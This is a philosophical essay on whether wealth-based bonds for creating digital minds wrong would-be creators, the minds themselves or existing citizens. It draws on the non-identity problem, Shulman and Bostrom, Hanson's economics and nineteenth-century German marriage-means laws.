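# Who Is Wronged When Only the Wealthy May Create New Minds

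## What it means to wrong someone by deciding who gets created

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and matters morally for its own sake. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes such minds as "largely hypothetical" for now, but philosophers already discuss the rules that might govern their creation. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom mention one possible rule, a bond that would require the creator to set aside enough money for a mind's needs before creating it. Such a bond is a wealth gate, meaning a rule or price that lets only people with enough money create a new mind.

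A wealth gate is open to two different objections that are easy to confuse. The fairness objection is that the gate treats would-be creators unequally, since it stops the poor from doing what the rich may do. The make-up objection is that the gate leaves the future with the wrong mix of minds, for instance a population that consists largely of minds wealthy people wanted. Would-be creators who are poor can obviously complain of unfair treatment, but there may be no one who is wronged by the mix of minds.

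Suppose a country sets the bond at $200,000. Marta and Joel have each designed a digital mind and want to run it. Joel pays the bond and runs his. Marta has only $30,000, so her design stays on a disk. Assume that each mind would have a life worth living and a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a typical human's, the threshold used in the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). Assume too that digital minds in this country can vote.

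The people who passed this law may have wronged Marta, the would-be creator it kept out, and the mind she would have created, which will never exist. They may also have wronged Joel's mind, which owes its start to a system in which only the well-off can make minds and might have grounds to complain about what that did to it. The neighbours may be wronged too, because everyone else's vote will weigh less if Joel and his friends create thousands more minds that think as they do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises a similar worry that giving every AI instance a vote would hand most political power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest.

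### Wronging, harming and making the world worse

To wrong someone is to violate a claim that this particular individual has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights, A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. An employee has a claim to her wages because her employer owes the duty to pay them to her, and not to the public at large. Who is owed a duty matters in practice. Katz, in *Contractualism, person-affecting wrongness and the non-identity problem*, imagines an erratic driver who hits and injures you. You can resent the driver, demand an apology and sue. Onlookers may think just as badly of the driver, but they lack your standing to do any of this.

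To harm someone is to make them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Adam Wingårdh, in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), calls comparative accounts like this dominant, though he argues against them. Some philosophers use the word more broadly, so that causing a person pain or disease counts as harming them even if they had no better alternative. Unless qualified, "harm" here means the comparative kind.

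Making the world worse is different again. An outcome can be worse because it contains less well-being, or less of whatever else makes outcomes good, and we can judge this without considering who the people in it are.

These three things often go together, as when a thief empties a pensioner's bank account, but not always. Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, discusses a case from the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein, in which a stranger lets himself into your house while you are out and takes a nap in your bed. He does not damage the lock, and he brings a hairnet and lint-free pajamas. You are no worse off and neither is the world, but he has wronged you. Drawing on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Healey suggests that your interests in privacy and in running your own life give you a general claim that strangers keep out, and that a stranger who ignores this claim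 wrongs you even when he leaves you no worse off.

*Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?* (Hurley and Weinberg, 2015) gives a harsher example, originally from James Woodward. An airline refuses to sell a Black woman a ticket because its staff are racist. The plane crashes and everyone aboard dies. The refusal saved her life, but the airline still wronged her.

Harm without wronging is even more familiar. *The Nature and Disvalue of Injury* begins with everyday ways people hurt one another, such as falling out of love. A lover who leaves you for that reason can make your life worse without treating you unjustly. The world need not be worse either, if the lover's new life goes well enough. So Marta has to show both that the bond leaves her worse off and that the lawmakers violated a claim of hers, even if she is much worse off.

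A choice about who gets created can make the world worse without making anyone worse off. That would sound close to a contradiction if the same people existed whatever anyone chose, at least if a world's value depends on how well people's lives go, but here the choice determines who exists.

### The young mother and the non-identity problem

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a fourteen-year-old girl who chooses to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives him a bad start that affects him throughout his life, though his life is still worth living. If she had waited several years, she could have given a child a much better start. Most people think she should have waited, and if asked why, they would probably say that having him so early was worse for her child.

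That answer fails because if the girl had waited, she would have had a different child, from a different egg and sperm. The boy she had would never have existed. Her decision could be worse for him only if his life were worse for him than never existing, and a life worth living is not. The answer also fails if, as some people think, causing a person to exist can benefit that person, because then she benefited her son.

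One can still say that waiting would have been better for "her child", if the phrase covers any child she might have had. Parfit compares this to a general who is always on the winning side because he changes sides whenever he is about to lose. It is true that his side always wins, but he has not shown the skill that this normally implies. Similarly, the girl's decision was not bad for the son she actually had. Parfit still believed that it would have been better if she had waited. The non-identity problem is the difficulty of explaining the objection to her choice, given that it did not make her son worse off.

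Johansson (2018), in *The Subject of Harm in Non-Identity Cases*, sets out the reasoning as an argument, which he adapts from David Boonin. Wilma can conceive now, in which case her child, Will, will have an incurable disease and a life barely worth living. Or she can take a pill every day for two months and then conceive a healthy and much happier child, Liam. She finds the pills inconvenient and conceives now. The argument runs:

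1. Wilma's choice makes no one worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. If it makes no one worse off in this way, it harms no one.
3. If it harms no one, it wrongs no one.
4. If it wrongs no one, it is permissible.

It follows that Wilma did nothing impermissible. A few philosophers, Boonin among them, accept this. Everyone else has to reject one of the steps, and which one they reject affects whether they think anyone was wronged. Someone who thinks that Wilma wronged Will without harming him can still call him a victim, while someone who thinks that she acted wrongly but wronged no one objects only to how the world turned out.

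The nap and the airline refute the step from "no harm" to "no wrong" as a general rule. Johansson accepts that people can probably wrong others without harming them, so he makes the step only in Wilma's case, and he adds that attempts to show that she violated Will's rights have not succeeded. Hurley and Weinberg think that they can succeed. Both sides would agree that the nap shows only that harmless wrongs exist. Showing that Wilma's choice is one of them requires identifying the claim Will had against her.

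Parfit remarked that the whole problem comes from "superficial facts about our reproductive system", and those facts do not apply straightforwardly to computers. The girl cannot have the same child later because the egg cell will be gone. Marta's design is stored on a disk, so if she saves for ten years, posts the bond and runs the same file she would have run today, she arguably gets the same mind, only later. If by then she has rewritten the design or bought a newer one, the bond has replaced one mind with another, much as waiting would have replaced the girl's child with a different one. There is no agreed way of telling one digital mind from another, and *Futures with Digital Minds* considered whether to stipulate one for its survey. So the non-identity problem can arise for digital minds, but one has to check whether it does in each case, whereas with human children one can nearly always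 assume it.

### Changing who exists and changing how many

Parfit classifies choices by whether they affect who ever lives and how many people do. A Same People Choice affects neither. If I carelessly bury broken glass in a wood and it cuts a child a hundred years later, that child would have existed anyway, and I have harmed her in the ordinary way. The young mother's choice is a Same Number Choice, because one child exists either way, but her choice determines which one. A Different Number Choice also changes how many people exist.

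A wealth gate can involve either of the last two kinds. In the story, only money limits the number of minds, so dropping the bond would mean two new minds instead of one. If the country's computers had room for only one new mind, and a lottery without the bond would have picked Marta, then the bond would have changed which mind exists but not the number of minds.

Parfit's Same Number Quality Claim, or Q, is a fairly simple way to compare outcomes in which the same number of people exist. It holds that an outcome is worse if the people in it have worse lives than the people who could have existed instead. Q gives the expected answer about the young mother without implying that she made anyone worse off. But it also implies that it would have been better if a different child had existed instead of her actual son. Parfit thought people could accept this even about themselves, since it does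 not imply that their existence is bad.

Q does not apply when the numbers differ. The obvious extension, preferring whichever population has the larger total well-being, implies that a vast population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose members flourish, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Going by the average avoids that result but creates other problems. As Roberts (2024) points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, it would then be wrong to have a very happy child if everyone else happened to be happier still. Parfit used the name "Theory X" for the principle that would cover all these cases, and no candidate has won general agreement. This makes it hard to judge a gate whose main effect is that fewer minds exist, because we need some view about numbers to say whether the missing minds make the world worse.

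### Person-affecting and impersonal reasons

On the person-affecting view, an act can be wrong, or an outcome worse, only if it is worse for someone. The view has obvious appeal because morality seems to be about how we treat people. In Jan Narveson's well-known version, which Roberts quotes, we are in favour of "making people happy" but neutral about "making happy people". Q, by contrast, gives an impersonal reason to prefer one outcome to another, a reason that does not depend on the preferred outcome being better for any particular individual.

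Parfit compares the two by imagining a choice between medical programmes when there is money for only one. The first would test pregnant women for a condition that handicaps the child, and would treat it. The second would test women before they conceive for a condition that causes the same handicap but always clears up within two months, and would advise those who have it to wait. Under either programme, 1,000 more children would be born healthy each year and 1,000 fewer would be born handicapped.

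Cancelling the pregnancy tests would be worse for the children born handicapped, because doctors could have cured them. Cancelling the tests before conception would result in just as many handicapped children, but it would not be worse for them, because they would not otherwise have existed and their lives are worth living. If we leave aside the parents and everyone else, the person-affecting view therefore implies that only the pregnancy tests matter. Parfit judged the two programmes equally worthwhile. He knew of some people who disagreed and more who did not, which is not much evidence by itself. But he also argued that people in one group are no worse off than people in the other would have been, so it is hard to see why their handicap would be worse to allow.

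If he is right, impersonal reasons can be as weighty as any others, but it is harder to base a complaint on them. Katz notes that if Wilma merely failed to bring about the better outcome, it is unclear who is in a position to blame her, and her own child seems to have the least ground to do so. The make-up objection to a wealth gate may likewise be a strong reason to vote against the gate even though no one can present it as a grievance of their own.

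Hurley and Weinberg build their case on a third kind of reason, which comes from what people may demand of each other rather than from what is better for someone or better overall. Your claim that I not lie to you gives me a reason not to lie, even if the lie would do you good or would stop two other people from telling equally bad lies. This reason is not impersonal, because it belongs to a particular person, and it does not fit the person-affecting view, because it does not depend on that person ending up worse off. If the fairness objection works, it probably rests on a reason of this kind. Marta's complaint would be that the law treats her in a way that others are not entitled to treat her.

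### What a complaint needs if it is to name a victim

A complaint of that sort requires an individual who exists or will exist, a claim that this individual has, and an act that violates the claim.

An act can wrong someone who is not yet alive. If someone carelessly buries glass and a child steps on it a century later, the child is wronged as much as any other victim would be. Martin (2024), in *Navigating Nonidentity*, quotes Scanlon's view that those who can be wronged are "all those who do, have, or will actually ...". This includes many future people but excludes those who might have existed but never do.

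The claim has to be more definite than an interest. Joel's neighbours may have an interest in his never creating anything, but that does not mean he owes it to them.

An act can go against what someone could normally demand without wronging them. Katz describes Clara, whose wife will die without a medicine that Esau has at home. Esau is on safari and can't be reached, so Clara picks his lock, does no damage and takes the medicine. Ordinarily this would wrong Esau, but here a reasonable Esau would have to admit that her reason outweighs his, and on Scanlon's theory that means she has not wronged him. Lawmakers might similarly try to justify the bond by telling Marta that it protects new minds from creators who run out of money.

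The four candidates face different difficulties. Marta clearly exists and the law stops her, but she must show that she has a claim, either to create a mind or only to have the same chance as Joel.

The mind she would have created raises a more basic problem. It does not exist and never will, so there seems to be no one to hold a claim. Johansson treats this as too obvious to need an argument when he says that Liam, who does not exist, has nothing to complain about.

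Joel's mind exists, so it can complain, and it may well have claims to decent treatment. Shulman and Bostrom write that once such minds exist, the complications about person-affecting principles "drop away". That is true of how people treat the mind afterwards, but it is less clear for the decision that led to its creation. If the mind owes its existence to the gate, one has to explain how the gate could violate that mind's claims. Parfit thought that a person who is glad to be alive might waive a claim of this kind, but Hurley and Weinberg reply that being glad afterwards is not the same as having consented.

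The neighbours clearly exist, and their claim to an equal vote is about as well established as any political claim. But each of them still has one vote. They would have to show that their claim also covers how much that vote counts, and then say who violated it: the lawmakers who set the bond, Joel when he created the extra voters, or whoever decided that each new mind should have a vote.

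## A bond for every new digital mind: Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion

The idea for the bond that keeps Marta's design on its disk began with a thought experiment about human babies. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people can pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and have a baby every few minutes. They think societies would probably respond by limiting how fast people may reproduce. Without a limit, at least a few people would have huge numbers of children they could not support, and any welfare system would soon go bankrupt.

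Shulman and Bostrom suggest the limit might be either a bond that parents would have to pay before making a baby or a quota of reproductive permits. Only the bond inherently makes reproduction depend on wealth. A state could give every adult one permit regardless of savings, and money would then matter only if people could sell their permits.

The reactor example is a test of whether such a rule is mere prejudice against machines. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever their minds run on, so a rule that restricts only digital minds looks suspect. They answer that we would also restrict human reproduction if humans could multiply like software, and that if that restriction would be acceptable, a similar one for digital minds may be too. The argument seems right, but it supports only having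 some limit. Someone can accept it and still prefer permits to a bond, and the fairness objection applies much more obviously to the bond.

Neither philosopher has worked out the bond in detail. Their half-sentence on it doesn't specify the amount, who would hold the money, or for how long. Bostrom and Shulman return to the regulation of reproduction in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), but they offer their propositions "very tentatively" and write that they are not ready to endorse them officially. The bond is therefore better treated as an idea worth examining than as a policy either of them defends.

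### Whom the bond would protect

Bostrom and Shulman argue that cheap, fast and perhaps industrial reproduction of digital minds causes problems that human reproduction causes slowly or not at all. A universal safety net would need limits on reproduction in the short run, not just in the very long run. When people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy has to regulate the creation of such minds or modify the rule of one person, one vote. The new minds also need protection, because the firms and states that make them may lack normal parental instincts.

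*Ten arguments for digital minds governance* adds that digital minds will be easy to copy but not necessarily easy to protect, so a state that promises each of them legal protection may have to limit how many there are. It also compares developers with parents. Both have a duty to support those they create, and parents usually do so without being told, but developers may not even recognise that they have created something that matters.

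A bond protects a mind only from its creator running out of money, by paying for its electricity and hardware. Bostrom and Shulman also worry about minds that have bad lives because someone treats them badly or because of how they are built. Joel could post his $200,000 and then torment the mind he created, or design one that is miserable however much money it has. The bond also wouldn't work without inspections, because Marta could run her design at home and tell no one. Bostrom and Shulman think society will need to govern what happens on any hardware that can run such minds, including privately owned computers.

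Shulman and Bostrom also compare limits on AI reproduction to campaign finance laws, which may restrict how billionaires and corporations use their freedom of speech. The comparison works well for a quota, but a bond is nearly the opposite of a campaign finance law, because a billionaire could still create thousands of minds while someone who can't afford the bond couldn't create even one.

### Sharing a fixed fund

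To illustrate the safety-net argument, suppose a fund pays out 1,000,000 units a year, shared equally among 1,000 people. Each gets 1,000 units, and a human needs 100 to live. Someone then makes 99,000 copies of a digital mind, and the law counts every copy as an equal member of society. The fund now has 100,000 recipients, who get 10 units each. If a copy can live on 5, the copies live comfortably, but any human who depends on the fund dies.

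The payments would have fallen to the human minimum long before that, once the first 9,000 copies had joined. This doesn't require malice, because the copies are only collecting what everyone else collects. Shulman and Bostrom point out that allocating the money according to how much good it does would be even worse for humans, since the same sum might buy a human one more day of life or a digital mind a year.

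One reply is that equal treatment does not require equal payments. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* gives the example of disability benefits, which hardly anyone regards as unfair to people without disabilities. A state could pay humans more because they need more. If the 1,000 humans got 100 units each and the 99,000 copies got 5 each, the total would be 595,000 units, leaving 405,000 in the fund. But the fund can support at most 180,000 copies on these terms, so it would fall short if the number of copies doubled once more, to 198,000.

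According to the same critique, Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence that digital minds will be cheaper to keep alive than humans. The example depends on this. If copies also needed 100 units each, they would fall below subsistence along with the humans, and their creator would have much less reason to make so many. The general problem would remain, though, because any fixed fund runs out if people can add recipients without limit.

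A bond solves this problem, because a copy that arrives with enough money to live on need not draw on the fund. The people the bond protects also have an ordinary complaint if the state fails to protect them. The 1,000 original recipients exist whether or not anyone makes copies, and without a bond the copying leaves them worse off. The puzzles about the young mother's child therefore don't arise for them.

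### Falling wages

People who live on their wages may need protection too. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) imagines a contract lawyer who is an upload, a computer model of a particular person's brain that behaves as that person would. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough to have a life worth living. The copy already knows contract law, so it can start work at once. Uploads like her keep copying themselves for the same reason until wages for contract lawyers fall to roughly the lowest level that any of them will accept. By then there are more contract lawyers than ever, a large share of them copies of one woman, and many of the previous lawyers have lost their jobs.

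For the economy as a whole, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, uses a standard growth model in which output is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Here A is the level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. A worker's competitive wage is what one more unit of labour adds to output, or αY/L. As long as only humans can do the work, L grows slowly and wages rise with output per person. But once machines can replace workers cheaply enough, investors keep building them until a machine's labour earns no more than an equally expensive ordinary computer would. From then on wages follow the price of computers. If that price halves every two years, as Hanson assumes in his numerical example, so do wages, and a worker who earns eight times what she needs to live on will earn just enough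 to live on after six years.

In the same example, output grows by 45 percent a year, compared with 4.3 percent without such machines. So people could become much richer while wages collapse, if they own a steady share of the capital. Hanson also finds that wages can keep rising if customers insist on some services that only humans can provide. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses a similar argument to conclude that wages could collapse. The world's supply of computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a huge task, so AI workers could soon outnumber the equipment they need to be productive. Theory alone does not settle whether wages would fall, because automation raises total output while cutting workers' share of it, and either effect could be larger.

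Even if wages do fall, a bond probably wouldn't help. A mind whose living costs are already covered can still take a lawyer's job, and it can afford to work for less than the lawyer can. The bond would protect the lawyer only if it were so expensive that few people created minds, and a quota would limit their number more directly. Hanson himself thinks we could all do better by accepting uploads, or at worst taxing them, than by trying to delay them.

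It is also unclear whether the displaced lawyer has been wronged. In an example from *Fairness, Costs, and Procreative Justice* (Elford 2023), Abi applies for a job, and then Isobel does too. Isobel's application worsens Abi's prospects, but Abi cannot call that unfair if they had an equal opportunity to get the job. The lawyer can reply that her opportunity was not equal, because her competitor applied 10,000 times. That is a reasonable complaint about copying, but it has little to do with whether the creator was rich.

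### Rakowski on who should pay

Even if nobody's wages fell and the fund never ran out, one might still think that Joel, not his neighbours, should pay for the mind he creates. Eric Rakowski argued the same about human children in his book *Equal Justice*, in a passage that Elford quotes. He wrote that babies "are not brought by storks whose whims are beyond our control" and that particular people are responsible for their existence. He asked what right two people have, once a society has divided its resources justly, to make everyone else settle for less than their fair shares by having a child.

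Suppose ten people have 100 units each, and one of them creates ten minds with equal claims to resources. If all twenty share the 1,000 units equally, each has 50, and nine people have lost half of what they had because of something the tenth did. Rakowski would say that the tenth should pay. But giving each new mind 100 units would take 1,000, which is ten times what the creator has, so either the new minds get less than everyone else or the creator must make fewer of them. The principle that creators should pay therefore becomes a rule that only people with money may create. The state has a reason to demand the money in advance, because the creator might have nothing left to pay with afterwards.

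Elford accepts that creators might have to pay but denies that fairness by itself requires it. He imagines two neighbours, Melody, who likes to play jazz, and Matilda, who likes to play country music, each of whom dislikes hearing the other through the wall. If only Melody plays, Matilda is worse off than her neighbour, but she could have played too, so the inequality is not unfair. In the same way, if everyone has an equal opportunity to have children, those who choose not to are not treated unfairly when they share the cost. There may be other reasons why people should bear the costs they impose on others, but someone has to argue for them. Elford also draws on Serena Olsaretti's example of a motorcyclist injured while riding recklessly. Perhaps she should pay for her hospital treatment, but few people think we should leave her to die at the roadside. Her choice to ride recklessly does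 not determine which of these consequences she should bear.

Both arguments assume a fair starting point, so they are less useful to the lawmakers who set Marta's bond. Rakowski's argument applies "after resources have been divided justly". If Marta has only $30,000 because her country has divided resources unjustly, his argument still implies that Joel should pay for Joel's mind, but it does not show that Marta's poverty is a good reason to stop her. Elford's defence of sharing the costs also fails in her country, because it requires an equal opportunity to create, and the bond takes that away. It would be unfair to tax Marta for Joel's mind while forbidding her to make her own.

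Thoma (2012) raises a related difficulty for luck egalitarianism, the view that people should be equally well off except for differences that result from choices they are responsible for. The view seems to imply both that children should have life prospects equal to everyone else's and that their parents should provide the resources for this. Thoma argues that these two requirements together demand too much where injustices already exist, because a parent whom society has given less than a fair share would still have to provide a full share for a child.

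### What 500 units buys

Suppose a mind needs 5 units a year and safe investments return 1 percent. The state might then set the bond at 500 units per mind, so that the interest would support each mind indefinitely. Someone with 400 units can create no minds, someone with 600 can create one, and someone with 60,000 can create 120. The richest person has 100 times as much money as the second but can create 120 times as many minds, because the second person's remaining 100 units are too little for another bond.

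The bond protects the minds and the fund. All 121 new minds have secure funding, and no bystander has to pay for them. But one person has designed 120 of the 121, which is what the make-up objection is about, and the person with 400 units has designed none, which is what the fairness objection is about. The bond was meant to ensure that each mind has enough to live on, and that doesn't require letting one person create 120 of them. A state could demand 500 units per mind and also limit each person to one. The first two people would then be equal or nearly equal to the third, depending on whether they could afford the bond, and only the person with 400 units would be kept out by price.

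A quota alone would not ensure that every new mind is supported. If each of the three people received 40 permits, the one with 600 units could legally create 40 minds but afford to support only one. The state would have to pay for the other 39 or leave them without support. Anyone who objects to the bond therefore needs to say who should pay instead.

One answer is that creators could pay as they go. *Parental Justice and the Kids Pay View* (Magnusson 2018) cites the insurer Liverpool Victoria's figure for the average cost of raising a British child to the age of 21, which is £229,251, or about £10,917 a year. That is the same order of magnitude as Marta's bond, but human parents spread it over 21 years and pay much of it out of income. Marta might be able to pay a mind's bills every month for decades without ever having $200,000 in the bank. So the bond tests whether she has savings, which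 is not quite the same as testing whether she can support a mind. Lawmakers could reply that she might lose her job, but compulsory insurance would cover that risk for a smaller payment up front.

She could also borrow the money and have the mind repay it. Hanson expects that some uploads would start life owing a loan for their own brain and body, and that they might still find life worth living. Unlike a bond, which would give the new mind money to start with, the loan would put it in debt.

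Magnusson gives a reason to object. He discusses a helicopter pilot who rescues stranded hikers without being able to ask them first and then bills them. The bill seems fair, since they would have died otherwise and she did not strand them. Patrick Tomlin has used such cases to argue that children may owe a contribution towards the cost of their upbringing. Magnusson replies that parents, unlike the pilot, put the child in need, partly to satisfy their own wish to raise one. Marta would be in the same position as these parents if she created a mind because she wanted to look after it and then charged it for the care.

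The lawyer's copy is a harder case because it remembers agreeing to the loan. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. If it is the same person, the loan is an ordinary debt. If it is a new person, it has inherited the debt along with the memory of accepting it, and remembering a promise is not obviously the same as having made one. Either way, repayment depends on the copy's wages, which, on Hanson's account, may be falling.

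### Emma and the company that made her

So far the excluded creator has been Marta, a human who wants to create one mind. But a bond could also exclude people who want to copy themselves, digital minds that want offspring, and firms. Some of these may have no claim to create, and firms seem to have the weakest case.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, tell the story of Emma, a whole-brain emulation (a program that mirrors the causal structure of a brain). A company called OpenMind makes her around 2080 from scans of thousands of volunteers. She needs the equivalent of several million years of processing before she can think at all clearly. To test whether she would harm humanity, OpenMind then tricks her into believing that she has escaped. When she makes a choice it dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tries again. It deletes many copies along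 the way and eventually sells her labour.

Bradley and Saad argue that OpenMind plausibly wrongs Emma in ten ways, starting with creating her. They give six reasons for this, and four of them concern what the company does to her:

- It creates her for its own purposes and has no plans to love her or to promote her happiness for her sake.
- It can foresee that it will harm her and that this will not be mainly for her benefit.
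- Her training takes so long that the harms far exceed those of a typical human life.
- It may have to create and destroy many failed versions to get one that behaves as it wants.

Human parents who did these things would wrong their children too. The other two reasons are about OpenMind's freedom to create. A company is not a welfare subject, meaning that nothing can be good or bad for it as things can be for a person. OpenMind therefore can't claim, as human parents can, that having and raising a child can be an important part of a worthwhile life. Nor can it appeal to liberal autonomy, roughly the freedom to run one's own life. OpenMind admits that creating Emma endangers humanity, and guarding against that danger would mean restricting Emma's own freedom to procreate.

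Bradley and Saad offer all six reasons together to support the judgement that OpenMind wronged Emma, so they are not directly discussing whether a firm has a claim to create minds. But the last two reasons are relevant to that question, and *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* cites them to show that some moral grounds for human reproductive rights do not extend to AI developers. If people should be free to have children because of what children can mean in a person's life, that reason does not apply to a firm that cannot afford the bond.

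A firm's defenders could point out that its owners lose profits and its customers may lose a companion they wanted. These are real interests, but an owner's interest in profit is not an interest in having offspring, and a customer who wants a digital child can make that claim herself. A small firm might also complain that the bond favours its larger rivals. That could be a good argument about competition policy, but it is a complaint about business, and a small taxi firm could make the same one about the price of a licence.

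A firm that can afford the bond gains no right to treat minds as OpenMind treats Emma. Bradley and Saad consider the defence that her life might be good on balance, perhaps because the company adds a lot of pleasure to offset the harm, and that she would not otherwise have existed. They answer with the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's example that even if you helped a colleague get a large pay rise, you still may not punch her in the nose. A generous bond is much like the pay rise in that it does not excuse harm.

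### Do the same reasons apply to everyone else?

They mostly do not apply to Marta. She has a life that can go better or worse, and she may want to love the mind and care for it for its own sake. But some digital minds would be psychologically mature from the start. If hers is, there might be little raising to do, and the experience could be less like parenthood than she expects. And if making her design required a process like Emma's, with failed versions and erased memories, her good intentions would not excuse it. Both doubts are about what kind of mind she makes and how she makes it, so they would apply equally if she were rich.

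The argument about autonomy does not obviously count against Marta either. OpenMind claims a freedom to create while planning to deny Emma the same freedom. Marta could consistently say that she and the mind she creates should both be free to have offspring, within limits that apply to everyone. If that mind were dangerous enough to require special confinement, she would face the same problem as OpenMind, but the law could ban dangerous designs no matter how much their creators could pay.

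People who want to copy themselves are welfare subjects too, but it is less clear how a copy benefits them. Hanson compares an upload considering making a copy to a parent considering having a child. Both would think about the cost, the life the newcomer could have, and how much they would like having someone similar around. But the lawyer in his example is neutral about having more people like herself, and someone else is paying for the copy. If she does not want its company, her reasons look more like OpenMind's than Marta's. Someone who wants a copy as a companion has a better case. Someone who wants a backup in case of death has a different case, because the purpose is survival rather than reproduction.

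Copying avoids most of the harms of Emma's training, because the original has already learned to think. But it also makes it easy to create many minds. Even if making one copy is part of running one's own life, making 10,000 mainly affects other people's lives, and the interest in having a companion is not 10,000 times as strong.

Digital minds that want offspring may have the strongest complaint against a wealth gate. If an emulation thinks and feels as a human does, raising a child could matter as much to it as it does to Marta. Bostrom and Shulman allow that the law may still set different rules on reproduction for minds that are easy to copy, because equal moral status does not always require equal rules. That is a reason to limit how many offspring an emulation has, but it does not explain why the limit should depend on wealth.

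Many digital minds would have no wealth. Emma earns nothing for her work and has no right to own property, so she could not post any bond. OpenMind has also given her an aversion to copying herself, so she may never ask to. If Hanson is right about wages, even digital minds that earn money might have barely enough to keep running. A bond that Marta would find difficult to post could prevent them from creating any new minds.

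A complication is that someone can design what these minds want. A firm that could not claim a right to create a million minds might create 1,000 that each long for 1,000 children, then cite that longing as a reason to let them have the children. It would be strange if this worked, but ignoring every desire that someone built in would be unfair to the minds, which did not choose their desires any more than humans choose to want children. Limiting each mind to one or two offspring would respect the desire without rewarding the firm much for creating it.

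If this is right, the bond is a poor way to select who may create new minds. It is easiest to post for large firms, which have no interest in parenthood, and hardest for digital minds without property, some of which may have as strong an interest in it as anyone. The lawmakers can answer that the bond was only meant to make sure new minds have support, not to pick out the people with the best claims. Marta may still ask why they chose to do that with a method that ignores her claim entirely.

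### How many minds this could affect

How much the treatment of firms matters depends partly on how many digital minds there will be. Derek Shiller of the research organisation Rethink Priorities suggests in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. He estimates demand for each kind of product and, separately, projects the supply of computer chips. His estimates are very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval spanning several orders of magnitude. He counts systems by observable traits, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn, so some of them might not matter morally.

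In Shiller's median case, most of these minds are consumer products such as virtual friends, personal secretaries and characters in computer games. Presumably companies would make nearly all of them. He does not expect computing power to be a hard limit on their number, so a bond could become one. At $200,000 each, bonds for a billion minds would total $200 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. The total would be far smaller if virtual friends were cheap to support, but companies would still have a reason to avoid the bonds.

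They might manage this fairly easily. Shiller points out that many current uses of AI, such as writing code and answering questions, may not require a digital mind, and that companies may make their products less human-like to gain acceptance. A bond would give them another reason to make that change. A company that sells secretarial software can switch to a product without a mind and lose little, but Marta cannot, because a mind is what she wants.

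## Marriage laws that required proof of means in nineteenth-century Central Europe

Governments have already imposed something close to a bond on human couples. In nineteenth-century Württemberg, Bavaria and several other German states, couples had to prove that they could support a family to get official permission to marry. Historians call this requirement the *politische Ehekonsens*, roughly "political consent to marriage". The laws restricted marriage, not birth, but in Württemberg the police could arrest people for having sex outside marriage, so a couple who failed the test couldn't legally have children.

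### What a couple had to prove

Württemberg dropped its older marriage restrictions soon after 1800 and brought them back in 1833. Lipp explains in *Das Zwangszölibat der Mittellosen* ("the compulsory celibacy of those without means") that the famine of 1816–17 and the slow economy that followed had left many people poor. Local communities had to pay for poor relief, and they hoped that fewer marriages among the poor would reduce the cost. The state made the rules stricter in 1852.

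The couple applied to the community council. Under the law, they could qualify with an independent trade, a farm, or a certain amount of money or capital. A factory wage did not count, however regular. Like Marta's bond, the law tested what people owned, not whether they could pay a child's costs as they arose. The council also looked into how applicants lived and could refuse people it considered wasteful or dissolute.

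John Stuart Mill, drawing on British diplomats' reports, wrote in *The Principles of Political Economy* that a couple in Württemberg needed 800 to 1,000 florins to marry in a large town, 400 to 500 in a smaller one and 200 in a village. Lipp puts a factory worker's yearly wage at 180 to 250 gulden (another name for florins). The figures may not come from the same years, but they suggest that a couple in a large town needed roughly three to six years of one worker's pay. Men also had to be at least 25, although richer men could get an exemption.

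A worker who had moved to a town for a factory job also had to pay to settle there as a citizen. In Esslingen, this cost 1,000 to 1,500 gulden around 1850, plus a tenth for each child. Only tax-paying citizens had full voting rights in the community, so the councils that judged the applications answered to the people who would have to pay if a poor family needed help, and not to most of the people they refused.

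Other places set different tests. Mill's sources report that to marry, couples in Mecklenburg needed a dwelling, artisans in Dresden had to be masters of their trade, and a man in Lübeck had to prove he had regular work and then buy the uniform of the citizens' guard. Several Swiss cantons let people marry but fined them heavily if they had not first shown that they could support a family.

Württemberg began to relax its marriage controls in 1862 and ended them on 1 January 1871, when it joined the German Empire. Bavaria passed a settlement and marriage law in 1825, revised it in 1834 and replaced it in 1868, according to the list of statutes in *Der Begriff Heimat in den Verordnungen des Königreichs Bayern* (2018). Bavaria kept some controls until 1916.

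### Mill's two victims

Mill, who is famous for opposing state interference with individual liberty, defended these laws in *On Liberty* (1859). He writes that they "do not exceed the legitimate powers of the state", though he leaves open whether they are a good idea in any given country. He argues that having children one cannot support is not a private matter, because it injures the child and everyone who lives by wages.

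Mill argues that creating a child without "at least the ordinary chances of a desirable existence" is a crime against that child. Suppose a council refuses to let a poor couple marry, and they obey. If they save for five years and then marry, they will have a different child, just as a young mother would if she waited. If they never marry, they may have none. Either way, the child Mill wanted to protect never exists, so the law has not made that child better off.

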